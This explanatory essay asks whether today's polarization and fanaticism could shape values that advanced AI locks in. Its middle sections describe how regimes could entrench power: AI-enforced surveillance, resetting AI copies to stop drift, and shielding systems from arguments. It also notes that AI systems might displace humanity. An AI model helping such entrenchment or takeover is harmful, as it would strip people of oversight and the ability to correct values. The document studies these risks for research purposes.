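# Whether today's political culture shapes the values locked in by transformative AI

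## The question and the steps it depends on

Several researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) think advanced AI could let the people who control it fix the values that guide civilization for a very long time, perhaps millions of years. If they are right, it matters where those people got their values, and the politics of their time is one likely source. Nobody can directly test whether today's political hatreds and certainties would affect such a future, because it hasn't happened yet. But the question breaks into steps, and there is evidence on some of them.

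Two imaginary countries have the same wealth, the same constitution and equally good engineers, and each is about to gain control of AI far more capable than any person. In the first, the parties disagree about taxes and schools, and people marry across party lines. In the second, supporters of each party regard the other side as enemies and expect to lose everything if they lose an election. A generation later, each country has settled on values that its AI systems will enforce from then on. Could an observer who read only the two sets of values tell which country had been bitterly divided? The effect of the political difference could disappear at several steps along the way, and most of the disagreement is about which steps those are.

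### Political culture and the two kinds of polarization

The two countries differ in their political culture, which is a society's widely shared attitudes towards power, opponents, compromise and the rules of politics. Political culture is separate from opinion on policy, so voters in both countries might want the same tax rate and still disagree about what election winners owe the losers.

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of polarization. Policy polarization, or ideological polarization, is the distance between what the two sides want the government to do. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people because they support the other side. Older work dealt mostly with policy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) has traced how scholars came to pay more attention to feelings. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes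 and colleagues (2018) treat the two as distinct because people can detest the other party without holding extreme opinions, and in some settings the dislike grows while the gap on policy shrinks. They still accept that the two are linked, since experiments that made a candidate look more liberal or more conservative also shifted partisan feeling.

The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer". Respondents to the American National Election Study rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract each respondent's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. The average gap was 22.64 degrees in 1978 and 40.87 in 2016. The gap grew mainly because feelings towards the other party became colder, though it narrowed between 2012 and 2016.

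Questions about marriage show a steeper change. In 1960 about 4 to 5 per cent of Americans said they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party; by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. Part of this may be distaste for politics, because the objection weakens sharply when the survey describes the future in-law as largely apolitical. Distaste for politics is a weaker explanation for the results of a scholarship experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe. Participants chose between two high school students, and about 80 per cent on each side picked the one from their own party. Even when the other party's applicant had clearly better grades, partisans chose that applicant no more than 30 per cent of the time. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) uses the same definition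 and examines whether such dislike harms democracy.

### Why fanaticism is something else

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long online essay about what fanatics might do with advanced AI, defines ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. The most dangerous form needs high levels of all three. The essay's hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" lacks certainty and could still change his mind. Someone full of hatred who rejects violence does far less damage. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical convictions for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

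Fanaticism and polarization can occur separately, because polarization is a relation between camps within one society. North Korea has no rival party for people to dislike, yet the essay classes it as one of three states clearly under a fanatical ideology. Voters in a polarized society can loathe the other party and still accept its victory.

Survey evidence supports this. A study summarized in PsyPost's *New study uncovers psychological roots of partisan violence in the United States* found that dislike of the other party was often unrelated to support for partisan violence, and was sometimes associated with less of it. Extreme ideology, left or right, was not a reliable predictor either. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) describes a poll of more than 8,000 adults in which support for political violence, and willingness to take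 part in it, stayed largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, through a highly contentious national election. The share who thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly. Bankert and Zingher (2026) found that hostility varied widely even among the strongest partisans, and that the strength of people's ideology and of their views on issues helped predict who was most hostile. All of these findings are from the United States and rely on self-reports.

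Polarization may lead to fanaticism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a spiral in which each side's extremists confirm the other side's worst fears. One of its examples is Weimar Germany, where the Communists' and Nazis' combined share of the vote rose from 13 per cent in 1928 to 56 per cent in 1933. The German economy collapsed in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of that rise polarization caused.

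The distinction between fanaticism and polarization also affects which attitudes might last. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. A fanatic who thinks that the wicked ought to suffer has a terminal value, and he could keep it after the party and the country in which he learned it are gone. Contempt for the other party's voters may have no target once the parties are gone. A bitterly polarized country with few fanatics might therefore have a smaller lasting influence than its present mood suggests, though a habit of refusing compromise could still shape whatever rules it writes.

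### Lock-in and the three factors

Transformative AI is AI able to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Value lock-in is an event after which the values held by powerful actors will very probably come from a much smaller set than was possible before. This definition of lock-in follows Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person would make very long lock-in technically feasible. They say much less about how likely such lock-in is.

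The definition of lock-in is broader than the term suggests. It does not require a tyrant, it allows society to keep changing within the limits, and it includes rulers who could change their minds but never will. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that it awkwardly covers both a rash decision to fix one person's current opinions and the settled view of a society that has already reflected at length and remains open to argument. The rash decision would preserve far more of today's politics.

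Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses a broader concept, which covers lasting effects on the future from events that could easily have gone differently. The second country's bitterness would be a clear case if it still showed in the country's values a million years later.

For that to happen, human beings must first choose values that then become fixed. Call the probability of this L. Next, the values of the deciders must still depend on today's political culture. The deciders are the people or bodies who control advanced AI when values become fixed, whether one person, a company, a government or a wide public. Call C the share of the present difference between the two countries that still shows in their deciders. Finally, the dependence must survive whatever reflection and advice, including advice from AI, the deciders go through before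 their choice becomes final. Call R the share that comes through. The expected fraction of the present difference that remains is then

L × C × R.

As a simplification, the formula treats the difference as lost in every future where no human-chosen values are locked in. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Illustration | L | C | R | L × C × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
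| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.384 |

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measured how harshly a country's values treat political opponents, and the two countries now stood 20 points apart. The expected remaining difference is 0.08 points in the low row, 1.5 points in the middle row and about 7.7 points in the high row. Two people who differ only moderately at each step, by no more than a factor of six, can therefore reach results that differ by a factor of 96.

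C and R can also be greater than 1. Members of fanatical movements sometimes try to outdo each other in zeal, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls a purity spiral, and this could make a small difference grow. Either factor could also be negative if a country reacted against its own bitterness by writing unusually generous rules.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) multiplies factors in a similar way. It splits the long-run value of an event into how much a state of affairs is worth per unit of time, how long it lasts and how far its duration depended on the event. The paper warns that multiplying the expected values of factors does not usually give the expected value of their product. This applies here because timing links the factors. An early lock-in leaves less time for political values to change, which raises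 C, and less time for reflection, which raises R.

Another invented example gives a sense of the error. Let early lock-in have a probability of 0.15, with C and R both at 0.8, and late lock-in also 0.15, with both at 0.2. L is then 0.3, and C and R each average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.075, as in the middle row. The correct figure is

0.15 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.102,

which is about a third higher, and the early case supplies 94 per cent of it. The simple product comes out right only if R means the expected difference after reflection divided by the expected difference before it, which here is 0.68. MacAskill and colleagues handle uncertainty in their own formula in much the same way, with ratios of expectations.

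On these numbers, the answer depends almost entirely on what happens if lock-in comes soon. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reaches a compatible judgement for a different reason. It argues that dogmatism slows science and puts off allies, so fanatics' prospects get worse the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

Concentrated power also links the factors. In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that a dictator may well want to entrench his power and is less likely to reflect at length, because nobody can make him listen to opposing arguments. That raises both L and R, but C might fall if the political culture around him had little influence on his outlook.

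### The four views and what is at stake

There are four main views on these factors. Those who expect today's politics to carry over argue that none of the three is small, least of all R, since a fanatic may not want to revise his creed. Those who think the outcome will depend on the characters of a few people dispute C, because those people's personalities, including dark traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism), may matter more than the politics around them. Those who trust reflection dispute R, because people with enough time, knowledge and good advice might discard much of what they inherited. Those who expect no present human values to last dispute L, because something other than human choice, such as AI systems with their own aims, may determine the future.

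Even a partial difference in values can matter as much as a difference in the chance of survival. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out the accounting. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that moves P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ has the overall effect

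(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

In the paper's example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent worse at all later times. With K₀ set at 1, the gain is 0.01 and the loss 0.05, so the government does net harm. Inherited politics could also change K without changing the chance of survival.

People who worry about extreme suffering in the far future have a further reason to care about this question, because K can fall below zero. Much work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what the person or body directing it wants. An aligned AI directed by a fanatic would try to carry out the fanatic's wishes, including a wish that enemies suffer, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come about this way. Even in a multipolar outcome, where several independent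 powers each control a share of the world's resources, a fanatical regime with 1 per cent of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an enormous scale. For someone who gives such suffering great weight, even the 0.004 in the low row may be too large to ignore.

The essay also offers some evidence that the wish exists. Its survey asked whether people should create hell, if there were none, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed and also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent did. The samples came from online panels that do not represent their countries, and only 1,084 of 3,082 respondents met the criteria for inclusion. Answers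 to such a strange hypothetical are also weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power.

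## How advanced AI could make values permanent

Rulers tried to make their values permanent long before AI. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names that meant they would stand forever. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. If every such attempt has to end this way, L is close to zero, and the bitterness of the second imaginary country will disappear whatever its leaders want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this example in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented the reversal if he could have enforced his wishes, and they argue that advanced AI would make such enforcement possible.

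### Why past regimes did not last

Foreign armies have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. A regime can also weaken when its own people see that foreigners live better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet Communist Party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because no one would live outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that people could set one up if a large enough part of the world wanted to.

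New technology also changed values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once civilization had invented every major technology. It could end earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it.

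Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A regime that automated its army, police and administration with loyal AI would not depend on people who could desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same point about dictators, who today need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings.

Rulers' deaths are the remaining obstacle to permanent values. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report that Stalin had a programme meant to make him immortal, and that Caplan sees an 80 per cent chance he would still rule Russia if it had worked. Sandberg, whom they interviewed, disagrees. He used records of political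 leaders to model how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power, and then removed the effect of ageing. In the model, this lengthened the average dictator's rule by only about four years, from roughly twelve. Sandberg explained that few dictators die of natural causes because most are removed by ambitious people in their own circle.

Caplan and Sandberg disagree about Stalin, but they are partly answering different questions. Caplan wants to explain why ideologies changed, while Sandberg measured how long individuals held office. If a dictator dies after thirty years and his successor reverses his policies, his death changes the ideology greatly but has little effect on the average term. Finnveden and his co-authors cited Sandberg's results before he had published them. Every dictator in Sandberg's records also needed human generals and policemen, who are the people who usually depose dictators,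 and AI could replace them. Ending ageing might therefore add four years to a dictator's rule in today's conditions and far more in a state with an automated army, though nobody can work out how much more from historical records.

### Storing values and building AI that pursues them

People who want to fix values for a long time need a record of them that can still be applied to new situations. Written texts do this poorly, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. An AI system could discuss a huge number of borderline cases with an institution's founders and then give rulings after they died. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, copies of the founders' minds could give the rulings. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution could preserve almost any values or rules this way, such as a requirement that major decisions be democratic,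 a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for one religion. If so, a political party's creed could be preserved as easily as a bill of rights.

Computers sometimes make small random errors, and over millions of years even rare ones would add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose each of five copies has a probability of 0.001 of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about

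10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million cases.

Five copies would still be too few for a very long period. An institution that took one such vote a day would take about 365 million votes in a million years and should expect three or four wrong results. With nine copies, a vote goes wrong only if at least five fail together, and the chance of even one wrong result in a million years is about 1 in 22,000. Going from five copies to nine takes less than twice the hardware and cuts the error rate by a factor of about 80,000. More efficient error-correcting codes exist, and keeping copies in different places would protect the record from earthquakes and fires.

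The record is useless without AI that acts on it. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that advanced AI has the goals its makers intend, and Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that anyone will find out in time. They argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively simple version of this problem. AI at roughly human level would be enough, so nobody would have to control AI far cleverer than themselves. A regime without serious competitors could check its systems by slow and expensive methods and ban any rival AI. Lock-in could work even if the AI's values differed slightly from its makers', because passing values on imperfectly once, to a system that lasts indefinitely, may change them less than passing them on imperfectly through many human generations.

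### Preventing drift

Error correction protects stored data, but AI that works in a changing world has to learn, and learning might change its values. People's values seem to be a mass of habits and intuitions that experience alters, and AI's values may turn out to be similar. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution keep an untouched copy of the original system. For each hard decision, the institution would start a fresh copy, whose values have had no time to drift, give it the relevant information and ask for its judgement.

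The briefing itself could bias the result. To reduce this risk, the institution can start several copies, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. It can also periodically reset the AI systems that do everyday work to a tested state. For jobs that need long experience, less experienced systems could supervise the work and block anything catastrophic.

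The calculation with five copies assumed that their mistakes are independent. That assumption is reasonable for random hardware faults, but copies of one mind share every flaw in the original. If some argument misleads all the copies in the same way in one case in a million, the majority will be wrong at least that often, however many copies vote. That is a hundred times as often as with five independent copies. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore recommend majority votes only against drift that is effectively random.

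Their remedy for systematic drift is harsher. The institution could find out which arguments lead informed copies to reject the judgement of uninformed ones, then keep all its systems away from those arguments. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical inquiry and technological progress altogether, so that no situation arose that the founders had not considered. A creed that would not hold up under examination could then persist because nobody was allowed to examine it.

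Finnveden and his co-authors accept that institutions willing to think hard about ethics might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. If so, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep different values for long. People who are already absolutely certain would see little loss in refusing, so fanatics who controlled such an institution could keep R high on purpose.

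Repeatedly resetting a mind and testing it in staged emergencies would be a serious moral wrong if the mind were human, and perhaps also if AI systems can suffer. Finnveden and his co-authors leave that question open, but they point out that unscrupulous people might use these methods anyway.

### Holding off rivals

The last step of the argument assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. To show that it could keep that power, Finnveden and his co-authors imagine one loyal AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. That comes to $87,600 a year per person, or about $700 trillion for eight billion people, roughly seven times the world's annual output. The price of computing has historically fallen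 by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would fall to between about $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after ten years.

Total surveillance will be affordable soon only if computing gets cheaper very quickly or the world gets much richer. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AI to bring about both. They also think stability requires far less than total surveillance. It might be enough to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a competing power or escaping into space.

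Natural disasters worry them less. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse this century, which at a constant rate would mean about one such catastrophe in a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, and AI running on nuclear power would not need plants. Alien civilizations could be a greater threat because they might be stronger than any institution from Earth, but a meeting is probably billions of years away.

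### How sure the three authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible, but they are surer of some steps than of others. They describe the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. They are somewhat less certain about building AI that pursues the chosen values and keeping it from drifting. They know of no particular, credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

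They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization that accepted complete stagnation could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20 per cent probability that this is feasible.

They comment only briefly on likelihood. One of their points is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, for instance, the chance is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. That would make L high, but C could be tiny after so long.

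They see disagreement between powerful actors as a larger obstacle than cost. AI might reduce this obstacle, because rivals could jointly build AI systems that enforce a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such a compromise could stay in force even after both sides regretted it.

### Other ways for values to last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also from Forethought, MacAskill accepts this argument and adds other mechanisms, several of which do not require a single dominant power. One is very long life. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind, or training an AI to closely imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives would also change people's motives, because a ruler who expects to live for centuries gains personally from staying in power, even if he has no ideology to protect.

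People who do die could still choose the values of those who come after them. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, and parents may one day be able to design their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed his subjects' preferences would have little need for surveillance, because they would sincerely approve of him. Even without a dictator, a generation that designs its successors might end moral progress while trying only to pass on good values, if that progress depends on young people growing up free of their elders' opinions.

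Self-modification would be the most direct way to preserve partisanship. MacAskill describes a political extremist who proves his loyalty by giving himself an irrevocable preference for his party, and a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as the wish to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to obey him. More moderate people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently abhor views their community rejects, and that pressure could be intense in the second imaginary country. It would matter in the long run only if the people who gave in also held power for a very long time.

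Concentrated power, whether held by a dictatorship or a well-meaning world government, removes the competition that has driven much of past change. But values could also last in a world with several powers if defence were much easier than attack, because each power could then hold what it had indefinitely. On Earth, periods when defence had the advantage have always ended, as attackers found ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks space might be different. If nobody can capture a settled star system, whoever is strongest or richest when settlement begins could keep that advantage forever.

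The evidence that defenders would have the advantage in a conflict between star systems is thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that attacks over such great distances would take a lot of resources and gain little, and that defenders could surround a star system with dust that would destroy any ship traveling near the speed of light. But they know of no standard discussion of the question, and they acknowledge that popular portrayals suggest the attacker would have the advantage. The economist Robin Hanson has described a colonization of space with far more variation and selection.

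### From ten years to a million

None of this technology has to be complete when the process starts. MacAskill describes a world government that is very probably secure for ten years, uses those years to secure itself for another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure itself for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, the first seventeen add up to more than a million years.

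Doubling is not enough by itself, because each period also has to be safer than the one before. To use invented numbers, a government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period has about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen. If its risk of failure instead starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, its chance of surviving them all is about 90 per cent. Better surveillance and more reliable AI might reduce the risk in this way, but a government could also use up its easiest improvements early.

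The rulers may not intend to hold power for so long. Fast progress in AI could bring new weapons and sudden shifts of power, so leaders might build strong controls just to get through the next few years. MacAskill thinks reaching escape velocity is probably already possible, and he does not rule out that the American founders did it.

Finnveden and his co-authors describe a similar gradual process and add that nobody would have to decide at the start which values to lock in. A group could first secure its position and then settle its values over hundreds of years. This weakens the case that today's politics will carry over, because the group's opinions would have time to change. But the first ten years would determine who belonged to the group, and today's politics could strongly affect that.

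### The objection that effects fade

Some people doubt that any of this matters, because they expect the effects of almost every action to "wash out" eventually. Civilization has always been changing, and very little that people did in the distant past seems to have made a permanent difference. These skeptics often make an exception for extinction, which they see as permanent.

MacAskill replies that values will not necessarily keep changing just because they have in the past, as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Values have kept changing because people died, could not control their successors, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes. This reply depends on the arguments about AI, and the sceptics could still be right if drift is impossible to prevent.

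He also argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. If both figures are 50 per cent, the chance that the region stays empty is only 25 per cent. Someone who expected those other civilizations to be as good as a human one should therefore value preventing extinction about 75 per cent less than a simple calculation that ignores them suggests.

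Sceptics face a similar difficulty with AI takeover. AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilization. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future has to believe that one civilization would be predictably better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement about humans and AI but not about a world dominated by the United States or by China. A sceptic could answer that human and AI values differ more, and more predictably, than the values of two human governments. That answer is weaker because the mechanisms described above could preserve cruel human values as easily as humane ones.

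MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, though he says he is not confident that the events behind this estimate will happen. A fall of this size could come from a one in three chance that everything becomes fixed, or from the certainty that some things become fixed while others stay open, so the estimate is not the same as a one in three chance of lock-in. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, so those other causes would remove more than a sixth of the original variance. They include every mechanism described here, and political culture could account for only part of their effect.

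## The view that today's politics will carry over

MacAskill argued in 2020 that the rise of fascism and Stalinism mattered more in the twentieth century than the invention of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that an ideology only has to survive until some event locks values in, because the people who still hold it can then make it permanent. Those who expect today's politics to carry over apply the same reasoning to the present. Political moods usually fade within a few decades, but if transformative AI arrives within ten years, today's won't have had time to fade.

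*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay by David Althaus and others that quotes MacAskill's remark, makes the fullest case for this view. Althaus and his co-authors concede that political swings might cancel out over thousands of years, but they claim that today's politics would have some lasting influence if transformative AI arrived soon. They think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world.

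### Why terminal values would matter more

Most people who have died since 1800 died of disease, hunger or old age, usually without anyone wanting them to. Technology has already cut deaths from infection and starvation. Althaus and his co-authors expect this trend to continue until a civilization controls its surroundings so well that most of the harm it suffers is chosen by somebody. Much more of what happens would then depend on what powerful people want for its own sake.

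A critic objected that wild animals suffer far more than the victims of any massacre, so people who want to preserve nature as it is might be the greater danger. Althaus replied that nature lovers do not want animals to suffer and would presumably accept a way to keep the forests and remove the pain, either outright or in return for something else they valued. Nobody can make that offer to a person whose goal is to make his enemies suffer.

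Much of today's political argument is about means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. Althaus expects these arguments to matter less if AI brings abundance, leaving disagreements about ends. Two hostile parties that both want prosperity would then have less to fight about, but fanatics would have as much as before because they disagree with others about ends.

The historical part of the case rests on a count of deaths from mass violence. Althaus and his co-authors examined the largest episodes since 1800, which killed about 253 million people, and attributed 69 per cent of the deaths to fanatical actors and 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. They are not historians, and they say they are unsure about many of the classifications. They left out famines they consider unintended, including about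 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in British India, because accidental deaths reveal little about what anyone ultimately wanted.

One reader of the essay objected that conquerors need no ideology. The Mongols killed on an enormous scale without thinking their victims evil, so the reader saw the real danger as a large imbalance of power. A co-author agreed that ideology is never the whole cause, but replied that a mere conqueror has no reason to make anyone suffer forever and could accept a bargain. This reply is convincing about the worst futures, but it does less to show that fanaticism will explain most of what goes wrong.

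For inherited politics to matter, the deciders must also keep their convictions as they gain power. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Both held these views before they built totalitarian states. Advanced AI might even make the state unnecessary, since a small group with obedient AI could do what once took a government. But Hitler and Lenin succeeded, while many other fanatics never came near power, so these examples show only that convictions can survive a rise to power, not how often they do.

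Fanatics are also hard to compromise with. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom could share a society of people who are both blissful and wise. No such arrangement could satisfy Nazis and Jews, because Nazi ideology requires that there be no Jews. Some fanatics would object to nearly every possible future, and might regard a world full of happy digital minds as an abomination. In an earlier post, Althaus pointed out that a fanatic's "wrongdoers" may include everyone who rejects the fanatic's ideology, and so most of humanity. The essay adds that fanatics may endorse their values even after reflection, which would keep R high.

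### How many fanatics there are

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 per cent of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. The figure draws on four separate estimates, which mostly use support for ideological violence as the sign of fanaticism.

| Ideology | Estimated fanatics (millions) |
|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 |
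| Radical Islam | about 400 |
| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 |
| Radical communism and other left-wing extremism | 5–50 |
| Simple total | 655–1,100 |

The final range is lower than the simple total because some people belong in more than one row.

The Christian estimate starts from a 2008–2009 survey of 19 African countries. It extrapolates that about 15 per cent of Africa's 700 million Christians, or roughly 100 million people, think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. It then adds about 50 million American adults who agreed in 2023 that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over all areas of American society. That statement does not mention violence, and someone could agree with it and intend only to vote. The two groups total 150 million, so at least 50 million of the Christian estimate is a judgement about other places.

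The estimate for Islam starts from around 350 million Muslims who support the death penalty for leaving the religion, a figure calculated mainly from a 2013 report covering 39 countries. It is raised to 400 million because the surveys missed several strictly governed countries, including Iran and Saudi Arabia. Only about 150 million Muslims said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified, so using that question as the test of fanaticism would give a figure less than half as large.

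The estimates in the other two rows are closer to guesses. The essay has almost no usable data on ethno-nationalists who would support ethnic cleansing, so the top of that range is eight times the bottom. The figure for communism depends heavily on how many of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members believe its doctrine. The essay suggests 5 to 25 per cent, partly because 40 per cent of members apparently believe in feng shui.

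As a check, the authors cite Gallup polls from 2008 to 2010, which imply that about 760 million adults think individuals or small groups are sometimes justified in targeting civilians. The number falls inside their range, but it supports the estimate only weakly because the polls asked the same kind of question. A person can answer "sometimes" with one desperate situation in mind, without being certain of anything or dividing humanity into good and evil. Much of the survey data is also 10 to 20 years old. The authors call their estimate highly uncertain and say it depends heavily on where one sets the threshold.

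Fanatics control a far smaller share of the world's wealth than their share of its population. The essay counts only three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output. Liberal democracies have roughly 75 per cent of output. If everyone alive had an equal say in the values to be locked in, fanatics might have 6 to 12 per cent of the influence. If influence followed the wealth of the states they govern, they would have about 0.5 per cent. Neither estimate covers the essay's greatest worry, that a fanatic gains control of a rich country or a leading AI company.

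### What the punishment survey adds

The essay's most direct evidence about terminal values is its survey on eternal punishment, in which roughly a tenth to a quarter of respondents, depending on the country, consistently wanted to create a hell for evil people. The Pakistani answers show why it helps to combine several questions to measure this. About 51 per cent of that sample agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer. Only 10.5 per cent met both conditions and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Since each added question removed about half of the apparent supporters, a fourth might have removed more. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents had passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency, the lowest rate of any country.

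Support for creating hell correlated modestly (0.26 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match) with several signs of fanaticism, such as the belief that some texts or traditions are always right and nobody should doubt them. The authors suspect that many people read the question quickly and answered as if it asked whether they disliked evil. But they argue that carelessness may offer less protection in future, because a powerful enough AI could make carrying out a wish as easy as ticking a box, and a person might never have to face what he had asked for.

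### Why fanatics may lose ground

Fanatics begin with little power, and Althaus and his co-authors give reasons to think they will find it hard to gain more. Fanatics make enemies of each other as well as of moderates. Communists and religious fundamentalists despise each other's beliefs, and nationalists from different countries fight over the same land. Liberal democracies can form alliances more easily because they need to agree only on some broad values and procedures. Fanatics do sometimes cooperate, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years, but then Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

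Dogmatism also leads to bad decisions. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, some of whom then helped the Allies. The Nazis also rejected much of modern physics as Jewish, which hampered their nuclear programme. The Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, a town of little military value, because of a prophecy about a final battle there. Talented people tend to leave dogmatic societies if they can.

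These weaknesses did not stop Nazi Germany from building the V-2 rocket or the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons. Dictators have often let engineers reason freely about weapons while forbidding free thought about everything else. They have also stolen technology they could not invent themselves. A regime that stole the files containing a trained AI system could acquire the results of decades of open inquiry without ever allowing such inquiry at home.

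### Why they may gain it

Most fanatics who came to power did so through coups or revolutions, and the essay argues that their certainty helped them. They are more willing than their opponents to use terror and to die for their cause. Their threats are also more credible, which helps them in bargaining. On average, full democracies spend about 40 per cent less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its military and nuclear programme.

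On this view, AI might make coups possible with little violence, which would open them to less ruthless people. Fanatics might therefore be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt one. They would differ much more from others in how they used power, because an ambitious politician who seized it would probably keep some doubts and some concern for other people.

Upheaval also helps fanatics gain power. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the founding of the Nazi party, and communist governments at their height ruled more than a third of humanity. Rapid change from AI could produce the same hunger for certainty that Germans felt in the 1920s.

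A long wait for advanced AI could weaken fanatics, as the economic harm from dogmatism builds up. As a hypothetical example, suppose the economies of the three fanatical states grew by 1 per cent a year and the rest of the world's by 3 per cent. The three states' share of world output would fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.41 per cent after ten years and 0.19 per cent after fifty.

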